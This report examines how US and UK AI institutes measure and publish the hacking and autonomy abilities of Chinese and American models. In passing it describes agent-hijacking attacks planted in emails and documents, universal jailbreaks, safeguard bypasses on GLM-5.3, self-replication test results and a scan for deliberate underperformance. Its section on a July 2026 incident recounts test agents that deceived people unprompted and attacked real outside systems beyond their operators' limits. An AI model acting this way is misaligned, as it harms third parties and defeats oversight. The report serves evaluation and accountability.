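CAISI (2026) describes the method in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who answer exam questions of varying difficulty. Each model has an ability a and each task a difficulty d, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between them. On the scale CAISI uses for its published scores, this is:

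chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − a)/400))

CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, giving equal weight to each domain and to each benchmark within a domain. A 400-point lead multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. For a hypothetical task with a difficulty of 900, the formula gives:

| Model | Ability score | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 | 30% |
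| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 | 64% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 | 89% |

If every model had attempted every task, this method would rank the models in the same order as a weighted average of their scores. Unlike a weighted average, it can also compare models that attempted different tasks, so CAISI can put 35 models and 16 benchmarks on one chart. DeepSeek V4 Pro attempted only some of the capture-the-flag challenges, and CAISI used the method to estimate its score on the full set, 32%, from those.

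The last step is to find an American model with a similar score. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score of 800 was close to GPT-5's. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, so the lag is about eight months.

The statistical error in this figure is fairly small. If GPT-5 also scored 800, the American frontier rose 199 points in the six months to Opus 4.6, or about 33 points a month. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score has a margin of error of 28 points, less than a month of progress at that rate. GPT-5's score also has a margin of error, so the combined error is somewhat larger.

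The eight-month lag is the age of the American model that DeepSeek had matched, and it would have been the same if American developers had released nothing since. It doesn't measure how long DeepSeek would need to catch up. GPT-5.5, which came out the same month as DeepSeek V4 Pro, was 460 points ahead, with 14 times the odds of solving a given task. At 33 points a month, DeepSeek would need about 14 months to close that gap, even if GPT-5.5's successors were no better.

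### The assessments so far

The series began in September 2025 with an evaluation of several DeepSeek models, which lagged behind the best American ones. That November, CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released. DeepSeek V4 Pro then became the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested.

In July 2026 CAISI judged GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, to be similar overall to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and similar in hacking to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Going by release dates, GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall and four months in hacking.

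CAISI's estimate of China's overall lag fell from eight months to six in one spring, but some of that drop may come from a change in the tests. In July CAISI left out the abstract puzzles, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had scored 46% against GPT-5.5's 79%, and added ExploitBench. GLM-5.2 was only slightly better than DeepSeek V4 Pro on the tests that both took, except in capture-the-flag challenges, and it was no better on PortBench.

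CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the model's release and before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes could run only a few tests.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models, average |
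|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench flaws that gave full code execution | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| The Last Ones, steps completed out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The 76% figure comes from The Decoder. Kimi K3 made progress on many flaws but never achieved full code execution, the most dangerous result, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. It completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network, in one of its ten runs. The two best closed models had done so six and seven times. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 2% to 40%.

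UK AISI and CAISI did not estimate Kimi K3's lag in months. Its overall cyber score is based only on ExploitBench and has a wider margin of error than the other models' scores. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 that AISI had reported for Opus 4.6, which would put Kimi K3 about five months behind on that range. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the joint test but 21.4% in CAISI's own July report, so it is safer to compare Kimi K3 only with figures from the joint test.

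Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and in early December it was still the newest model in NIST's list of assessments. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. In their own simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

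Testers without a rival product also found GLM-5.3 to be a large advance. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security company Irregular found that the model could complete three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

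A model can also be dangerous when it is months behind the leading models. In an October study listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

### Autonomy risks outside these tests

None of CAISI's benchmarks for GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4 Pro tests whether a model can copy itself, hide from its operators or sabotage research, or measures how often an agent takes unsanctioned actions. The joint test of Kimi K3 was even narrower. These lags therefore don't show whether Chinese models are harder to control than American ones.

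CAISI's closest test is of agent hijacking, in which an outsider plants instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks and used the most effective one for each situation. None succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these better than the other open-weight models but worse than the American closed ones. The results are useful to a company that wants to use the model, but an agent that resists hijacking may still go beyond what its owner told it to do.

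CAISI also measured how readily GLM-5.2 helps with attacks. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which asked it to build attacks without stating a harmful purpose. These results concern misuse by people, and they are only a lower bound on how readily the model would help an attacker, because anyone with the weights can train it not to refuse.

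Separate tests by Irregular provide some evidence about the missing risks. They found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne. That finding would be easier to interpret alongside results from the same test on American models, because the British institute has seen American models overstep too.

### Why estimates of the lag differ

In the same month as CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the closed frontier in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten in its internal tests through most of 2025. In May, the research group Epoch AI (2026) put the average overall lag of open models since January at four months. In October, its *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026) compared GLM-5.3 with closed models on a separate index of hacking ability.

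| Source | Open model | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | About 8 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow cyber tasks | 5 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Four domains | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking benchmarks | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Narrow cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Leading open models | General index | 4 months |
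| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | 6–7 months |

The choice of tasks explains much of the spread in lag estimates. In CAISI's May results, DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks but solved only 32% of the capture-the-flag challenges, while Opus 4.6 solved 46%. Its lag would therefore be shorter on a mathematics test than on a hacking test. Item response theory puts these results on a single scale by assuming that the same tasks are hard for every model, and the combined lag depends on how much weight each subject gets.

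AISI's headline range also leaves out its worst result for an open model. On The Last Ones, a hacking test, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier in hacking even when it came out. DeepSeek V4 Pro was therefore more than seven months behind the frontier on that test.

The Chinese developers' own figures are more favourable to them than CAISI's. DeepSeek's results suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as models released only two months earlier, and Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private so that no developer can train on it. On the public SWE-Bench Verified, the same two models are only about four points apart. GLM-5.2 would show this pattern if it had seen some of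 the public problems in training, but the pattern could also mean that rewriting a whole program, as in PortBench, takes skills that fixing a single fault, as in SWE-Bench Verified, doesn't.

However, outsiders can't check whether a private test is fair. CAISI has an interest in the result, since its parent agency describes it as part of an effort to advance American leadership in AI. In response to suspicions of cherry-picking, CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing DeepSeek V4 Pro's results. That rules out dropping tests because a Chinese model did well on them, but it doesn't show that the set was balanced to begin with. CAISI's agreement with AISI is more reassuring, since AISI used a different set of tasks and also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 in hacking.

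Token limits can change the measured lag when they lower one model's results more than another's. The Decoder (2026) describes a study by Lyptus Research in which GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the limit rose from 2 million tokens to 10 million. At the study's doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals ten months of progress, which is longer than most of the lags in the table. AISI's narrow tests didn't have this problem, because each open model still matched the same closed models when AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million.

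Equal token limits also do not account for price. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one Opus run. The lag at equal cost may therefore be shorter than the lag at equal tokens, if the cheaper model benefits from more attempts.

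Finally, the estimated lag depends on which closed model counts as the match. Epoch AI described its average gap of eight index points as similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models about eight months apart, so using them to convert points into months would give twice Epoch AI's estimate of four months. Such differences arise because the frontier moves in jumps. An open model that scores just below the closed model that made a big jump has matched only the one before it, which may be months older, and a few more points would cut its lag sharply.

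Developers' release policies also affect how far behind open models appear to be. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected partners. An open model that equals it could be a few months behind the best model in existence but ahead of anything the public could use in April. The comparison with the best model is probably more useful for defenders. AISI regards the lag as time for people with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. But AISI doesn't predict that open models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

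### The International Network's joint test

Government institutes also test models together without trying to rank them. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such effort on agents, with participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the European Commission. One strand covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the other covered cybersecurity.

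The group assembled 79 tasks each for fraud and leaks, mostly from public benchmarks. In some, the user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request is innocent but a file contains hidden instructions to send the user's money or data to a stranger. A few of the leak tasks have no attacker. For example, an agent might be asked to post tweets from a file and not notice that one includes a password.

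The group wrote the tasks in English and translated them into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Translating the requests was fairly easy, but the agents' tools are computer code, and the participants had to discuss which parts a programmer in each country would leave in English. Tools simulated by a language model gave different outputs from one run to the next, so the participants replaced them with hand-written ones so that agents would meet the same conditions in every language. In the cybersecurity strand, participants examined similar issues with settings, namely variations in the prompt and bugs in the virtual machines.

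Two models acted as agents and two others as judges, and people then marked the same transcripts. The main measure of a judge was its discrepancy rate, the share of tasks on which its pass or fail verdict differed from the human one. If people can give a verdict on 90 of 100 tasks and a judge disagrees on 18 of those 90, its discrepancy rate is 20%. If the judge wrongly passes nine of those 18 tasks and wrongly fails the other nine, its overall pass rate will still match the human one, so a matching pass rate is poor evidence that a judge is reliable.

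The discrepancy rate may be too low, because the human markers could see the judges' verdicts and may have followed them in doubtful cases. The rate also excludes disagreements about why an agent failed. One judge was at a further disadvantage because its developer claims support only for English. The group had used one judge in its previous exercise and added another as a second point of reference.

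Seah and colleagues write that results and model capabilities were "not the primary focus" because agent testing was still so new, and they call the two agents only Model A and Model B. A ranking would have meant little anyway. Model A was larger, and it was closed while Model B was open, so either difference could have explained a gap in their scores. The pass rate also mixes safety with skill, because on tasks without an attacker an agent failed if it leaked a password, refused an innocent request or couldn't operate its tools. Model B's developer supports only three of the nine languages, so a low score in Korean might show only that the model hadn't understood the task.

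## Deciding what to publish, and in what form

Institutes limit what outsiders learn in several ways, such as calling an agent "Model A", as the joint exercise did. According to UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies for its first two years. It began publishing regular overviews in December 2025 because it thought the public needed data on where AI was heading. But it still has to decide for each test whether to publish, whether to name the model, and how much of the method to describe.

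### Results that stay private

AISI briefs government departments and national security partners, and runs exercises to help them plan for new AI abilities (Beaumont, 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*). A briefing can include details that would be dangerous to publish, such as a working attack method. Developers receive results privately because they can fix the problems testers find. Beaumont reports that biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get past a model's safeguards for many kinds of harmful request. Publishing such a technique before the developer had fixed the vulnerability would give it to the people the safeguards are meant to stop.

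Keeping results private prevents outsiders from checking them, and often from knowing that a test took place. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but NIST's list of CAISI news shows only a handful of published model assessments. A model with no published report may have done well, done badly or never been tested. The published results may also be unrepresentative. An institute would make dangerous abilities look more common than they are by publishing only striking results, or less common by publishing only reassuring ones.

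### Reports on named models

In December 2024 the American and British institutes published a joint report on a pre-release version of OpenAI's o1. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as they were then called, tested its abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development. Each institute ran its own tests, and both gave OpenAI their initial findings before the model's release. The institutes wrote the report, but they depended on OpenAI for access to the model, which they had for only a limited time.

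Staff spent much of that time getting the tests to work. They ran a small set of tasks, read the runs, and adjusted the prompts and environments. They then ran the full set, found some remaining problems, went back to the small set, and ran the full set again. Because o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, they also gave the agent simple ways to recover from errors. They expected users with more time to find further ways to improve its performance.

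The institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that any system was "safe or appropriate for release", and made no claims about other versions of o1. These warnings are justified, but they leave customers unsure how many of the results apply to the product on sale. The tested version lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public one. The institutes identified each comparison model by the exact dated name that programmers use to request it, but described o1 only as a version released on 5 December. A tester that can't disclose which checkpoint it tested could at least give the test dates.

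The UK AISI now reports many of its results on named models in posts on its own website, such as its evaluation of GPT-5.5's hacking ability. It writes these posts itself but can hardly publish one before the developer has announced the model, so the developer has a large influence on the timing even when it has no say in the wording.

Developers have more control over system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. A card may include a passage on tests by an outside institute, but the developer decides where it goes and what surrounds it. A short summary can be accurate and still omit the token limit or an unfavourable comparison. Readers should look for the institute's own account and, if there isn't one, attribute the summary to the company. They should also note the card's date, since a company can revise a card after publication, as OpenAI did with GPT-6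 Astra's.

### Results without names

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 models without naming any of them. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presents it as a summary meant to "cut through hype and misinformation". The UK AI Security Institute says it left out the names because it wanted to show general trends, not compare models or developers. It doesn't always withhold names, and had released results on Claude Opus 4.5 a month earlier.

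Specialists can probably guess the names of many of the anonymous models, because the charts plot models by release date and only a few companies release leading models, but a minister or a journalist probably can't. Leaving out the names also makes it harder to compare the results with anyone else's tests of the same models.

Combining the results also hides declines in performance and which model earned each score. Some of the charts show only the best score so far, so the line would stay flat if a developer's new model did worse than its old one. The best scores in hacking, biology and software may come from three different models rather than one.

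AISI also withheld its methods for high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, because a full description of a test in dangerous biology could partly serve as a guide to doing the work. Keeping tasks secret also prevents developers from training on them, as with CAISI's private PortBench, but outsiders then cannot judge the tasks.

Using both public and private tasks partly solves this problem. In the o1 tests, the British institute used 47 hacking challenges, 15 from public sources and 32 of its own. Anyone could rerun the public ones, and testers could compare a model's results on the two sets for signs that it had trained on public answers.

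The appendix to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* contains several warnings that affect how to read the charts. Some tested versions had different safeguards from the public ones. The institute may also have underestimated the most that models can do, for reasons related to computing power and scaffolds. It also warns readers not to make too much of small differences between models. Few people who see a chart will read the appendix, so a warning that could change the meaning of a headline number should appear next to that number.

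### What a reader needs to know about a test

A score is hard to interpret without the choices behind it. The table shows how four published reports dealt with six of these.

| | AISI's first post, May 2024 | o1 report, December 2024 | Trends Report, December 2025 | CAISI on GLM-5.2, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Five public models under code names | o1, pre-release version | Unnamed; some later checkpoints plotted at the original release date | GLM-5.2, public weights |
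| Tasks and runs | Ten runs per short task variant, five per long one | US hacking test: 40 tasks, ten runs each | Usually ten runs per task | 41 browser flaws, 285 hacking challenges, 489 software problems |
| Human comparison | Experts' time estimates | US hacking test: time the first competition team took | Science: PhD holders' scores. Software and hacking: estimated times | Compared with American models |
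| Limit on a run | 300,000 or 10 million tokens | US hacking test: 100 messages | Less computing than models could use | 500,000 or 1 million weighted tokens on most benchmarks |
| Scaffold | Command line, Python and file tools | Simple loop, adapted to o1 | Not always tailored to the model | Simple |
| Safeguards | Publicly available models | Some planned safeguards missing | Sometimes different from the public version | Learned refusals left in place |

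The fourth row gives limits in three different units. A message can be one line or several pages, so nobody can convert 100 messages into tokens without the transcripts. If a model had less compute than it could use, its score is probably too low, but that alone doesn't show by how much.

Readers also need to know how successes were counted. In the American hacking test, o1 solved 45% of tasks when one success in ten attempts was enough, and an average of 35% on a single attempt. The best comparison model scored 35% and 30%, respectively. Someone who compared o1's single-attempt score with the other model's ten-attempt score would conclude that the two had tied.

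Error bars need an explanation too. US AISI and UK AISI drew theirs one standard error either side of the average. If the errors are normally distributed, such a bar contains the true value only about two-thirds of the time, and a 95% interval would be nearly twice as wide. For o1's 45% on 40 tasks, one standard error is about eight points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 30% to 60%. The institutes also warned that their bars don't show how much the results would change with a different agent design.

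A report should state that reviewers checked the transcripts and what they checked for. For the o1 report, specialists from the American institute, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) read transcripts of the hacking tests. They gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were and how the models' strengths would carry over to real work. The automated scan in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* searched for deliberate underperformance, and a model could pass it even on tasks that no real attacker would face.

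### Draft standards

In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST writes that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations are "only beginning to emerge". It asked for comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft about automated tests of language models and agents. Following the draft is voluntary. The International Network has a separate list of key practices.

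A related NIST publication on statistics distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, according to the trade publication Executive Gov. The choice between the two can change the stated uncertainty severalfold. In the earlier example of a model that averaged 52.5% on eight tasks, the standard error was 15 points for tasks of that kind in general. For those eight tasks alone, it would be between three and four points, because only chance variation between runs would matter. A report that gave the smaller error under the heading "hacking ability" would greatly overstate the precision of its result.

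In November 2026 the institute added a draft on uplift, the improvement in what people can do when a model helps them. The draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until 22 February 2027. (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI.) Tests of autonomy leave people out, so they don't measure how much a model that can't finish a task alone may help someone else finish it.

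Uplift figures are easy to misread. In one AISI study, people without scientific training tried to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds compare successes with failures, so this doesn't mean that the model group was 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 10% of the internet group succeeded, 34% of the model group did. If 50% of the internet group succeeded, 82% of the model group did, which is only 1.6 times the rate. Publishing both groups' success rates beside the odds would prevent the confusion.

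### Reporting incidents

When a test goes wrong, the people affected may speak first, and other organisations may publish their own accounts. After AISI reported on the July 2026 incident, OpenAI and Anthropic published analyses. OpenAI's account added details about what the prompt had and hadn't forbidden, which readers needed to judge how far the agents had disobeyed.

In October, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued guidance on such cases. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices. The last three cover reporting: coordinating with the people affected, notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

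The guidance covers significant actions that nobody instructed an agent to take and that break the operator's limits, whether or not they affect an outsider. The limits can be "explicit or implicit", which would help in a case like July's, where AISI had never told the agents not to manipulate people. The definition leaves out actions caused by an attacker's planted instructions, since the agent was then doing what someone told it to do. The guidance covers near-misses separately, so an organisation can learn from an agent that almost exceeded its permitted scope.

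The agencies list severity scores as future work. Until they agree on a scale, each organisation decides for itself what is serious enough to report. A company may well set its threshold higher than an outsider would.

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes formal reports to a designated government body from the continuing exchange of lessons among developers, researchers and governments. Both are awkward for a government institute that causes an incident, because it belongs to the government it would notify. The main protection against a self-serving account is then a public account or a review by someone outside government.

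### Publishing less in Washington

The United States seems to have become more selective in 2026 about what it publishes. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relays another outlet's report, based on unnamed sources, that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

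CAISI continued to publish some research, although that November story describes it as having stopped. It published assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in September, and NIST's list also includes the later guidance on incidents and uplift. The assessments that continued were of Chinese models, and the institute has orders to publish those assessments. Some included American models for comparison, so readers could learn how GPT-5.5 did on a hacking benchmark, but only from a report about a competitor's model.

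The same story, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, says that officials at the institute were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and money. It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has had no permanent director since the last one resigned. The White House didn't answer specific questions about it.

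No published evidence shows that anyone has altered a CAISI finding. But CAISI reports to political staff and publishes little about American models, so outsiders have few ways to find out. If it published the date and subject of every completed test, even without the results, readers could at least see which results it had not published.

The rules for American testing are also secret. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued to obtain the voluntary framework that the White House finished in August (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government first responded with 132 pages, nearly all blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce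 key documents despite an agreement reached in September.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes that refusal, which covered 30 records totalling 60 pages. One was the seven-page framework, dated 31 July. The government cited exemptions for classified information, information that another law keeps secret, and privileged internal discussion. Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer for Protect Democracy, told Marcus that such secrecy is "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and for avoidable mistakes.

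The case for secrecy is much stronger for some documents than for others. A description of how a model broke into a network could help an attacker, but it is harder to see how the terms on which a company joins a voluntary scheme, or the legal authority for the scheme, could do so. Protect Democracy had asked for both. Without them, readers can't tell whether a company's decision not to release a model was a free choice, or what a company that agreed to testing had promised.

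### Depending on the companies being tested

The British institute publishes more, but it too relies on developers for early access. Beaumont says developers keep cooperating because AISI's tests are "rigorous, reproducible and grounded in real‑world risk". That may be true for the developers, who can see how their own models did, but outsiders can't reproduce a test whose tasks are secret.

AISI also works with some of the companies as a research partner. Its agreement with Google DeepMind provides for shared data and joint publications, and the government has broader agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with the institute. These agreements give AISI's researchers access to information they couldn't get otherwise, and the institute risks losing that access if a company takes offence at a report.

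AISI's record suggests this hasn't stopped it from publishing bad news. It named Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol after the July incident, and reported GPT-6 Astra's attacks in simulations. It has also said it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, though without ranking the developers. Outsiders can't observe how many other results it softened, delayed or left out, so the published record is good evidence that AISI can criticise a developer but much weaker evidence that it always does so when it should.

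ABC News compares AI testing with car safety, where American officials run vehicles into walls, share the data and set national standards. Unlike a crash tester, who can buy the car, an AI institute needs the maker's consent for the most useful tests of a closed model. Without it, the institute can buy access only once the model is on sale, and then usually with the safeguards on.

An institute can still protect itself by settling the terms of publication before it sees any results. The access agreement could let the developer correct errors and ask for dangerous details to be removed within a fixed period, but leave the conclusions and the decision to publish with the institute. The report could state which version of the model the developer supplied, what the developer saw before publication and whether the institute removed anything at its request. A developer could refuse these terms,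 but it would have to do so before knowing whether the results were embarrassing.

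## Explaining a result to policymakers and the public

Even when an institute writes its own conclusions, they can change before they reach the public. A finding usually goes from a technical report to the report's summary, then into a press release and news stories, and at each step someone decides which conditions to keep. Three of AISI's findings on autonomy lost conditions this way, and for two of them this first happened in AISI's own summary.

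### The rise from 5% to 60%

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives its self-replication result in both the executive summary and the body. The summary reports only that the success rate rose from 5% to 60% and that there is no evidence yet of models trying to replicate spontaneously. The body adds that the figures cover only 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations, that the tasks are simplified, and that models are "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". A minister who read only the summary could conclude that AI now succeeds at copying itself six times out of ten.

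Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* is more careful than that summary because it reports the rise alongside AISI's view that models would probably fail in real conditions. However, it wrongly lists access to new computing resources among the models' weaknesses. AISI found that models were good at obtaining computing power but bad at setting up copies of themselves on it. The article also makes the common mistake of reporting AISI's odds ratio of 4.7 for virus protocols as "almost five times more likely".

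The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), understated the twelvefold rise in self-replication scores. It gave no figure for the rise and mentioned only "early signs of capabilities linked to autonomy, but only in controlled experiments". It led instead with a 40-fold improvement in safeguards, a figure that compared two models' defences against biological misuse. AISI had found much less progress elsewhere. techUK, the trade association for Britain's technology industry, described skills related to self-replication as "increasing", also without a figure.

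A week later, Werner (2025), in *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same report. AISI had reported progress in both capabilities and safeguards but hadn't compared how fast they were advancing.

### What was doubling

AISI's report estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete half the time was doubling about every eight months. Its executive summary includes a version of this but opens with the looser claim that "Performance in some areas is doubling every eight months". Most readers would take performance to mean a score, but a 60% success rate can't double. Hyperight's *AI Security Institute Reveals Most Advanced AI Now Surpasses PhD Experts* repeated the looser version. It also said the rise from 10% to 50% on apprentice-level tasks took "just one year", although AISI's starting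 point was early 2024, well over a year and a half before the report.

Unlike AISI's opening line, the press release and Transformer both correctly described the duration of tasks as doubling. But neither mentioned the 50% success rate or that AISI described eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time. Leaving out the upper bound made the finding sound less urgent, since AISI meant that task lengths were doubling at least that fast.

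AISI published its shorter doubling-time estimate of 4.7 months in May 2026, in the same post as new results on its cyber ranges. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) opened with the ranges. This is understandable, because an event such as the first completion of a test is easier to explain than a doubling time, a rate that makes sense only when several conditions are stated. Shah did keep the important qualification that AISI had tested a newer checkpoint of the model.

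### The July 2026 incident

When agents acted against real people and organisations during an AISI cyber test, some headlines inflated the incident and others understated it. *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* (Moon, 2026) suggested a much wider attack than AISI had found. Eastern Eye reported "19 security incidents", although AISI had declared one incident and said the 19 actions "were not separate incidents". *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) said the testing had "gone haywire" and compared it with cases in which models "broke free of their constraints". AISI's agents used an internet connection that AISI had given them, so they hadn't escaped from anything. Alspach did quote AISI's account at length.

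The headline of Stanciuc (2026), *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, understated the result. It obscured the most serious fact, which was that the agents had acted outside the lab, on the live internet.

Some errors came from combining two stories. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reported that models "sometimes succeeded in" compromising outside systems. This was true of a separate test by the security company Irregular, but AISI found that its own agents' most serious attempts had failed. The article also called AISI a "firm". It mentioned the unusual test conditions and AISI's uncertainty about what the agents believed, but left out the number of runs, so readers couldn't tell whether 19 actions were many or few.

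The word "unprompted" caused a subtler problem. AISI had used it to describe the agents' deception, which nobody had told them to attempt, but Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* applied it to the attacks. These were only partly unprompted, because AISI had told the agents to hack simulated targets and they chose the real ones themselves.

Articles were often more accurate than their headlines. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) uses the phrase "went rogue" for the models in its subheading, but its text includes the figure of 10 runs out of 122, the faulty instructions and AISI's call for caution. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) likewise describes the "deliberately permissive test conditions" below its headline.

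"Rogue" also suggests that the agents had turned against their operators, but AISI's main explanation was that they were trying too hard to finish the task. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the genie that grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. Willison wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies". That wording leaves out the agents' part but reminds readers that the institute was running them.

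### One sentence without its conditions

AISI's one-sentence explanation of its result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a good example of how to report a capability. AISI estimates that, in its own test setup and with 2.5 million tokens per task, the model would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's narrow suite. Leaving out any of these conditions would make the claim false or misleading.

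| Condition removed | Resulting claim | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% success | Sonnet 4.5 can do hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes | It would fail about one attempt in five |
| Human time | Sonnet 4.5 can hack by itself for 16 minutes | The 16 minutes describe the expert's work, not the model's |
| Experts | It can do hacking tasks that take a person 16 minutes | An untrained person might need days or never finish |
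| Token limit and setup | Sonnet 4.5 can't reliably do longer tasks | It probably could with more tokens or a better scaffold |
| Similar tasks | It can do most of a hacker's 16-minute jobs | The suite doesn't test skills such as avoiding detection |
| "Estimate" | It succeeded in 80% of its attempts at 16-minute tasks | AISI read the figure off a curve fitted to tasks of many lengths |
| Model's name | AI can do 16-minute hacking tasks | By the time AISI published the sentence, a newer model had solved every 12-hour task in the suite |

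Leaving out the similarity of the tasks makes the model seem more dangerous, while leaving out the token limit makes it seem less dangerous. Cutting all the caveats could therefore skew a summary in either direction.

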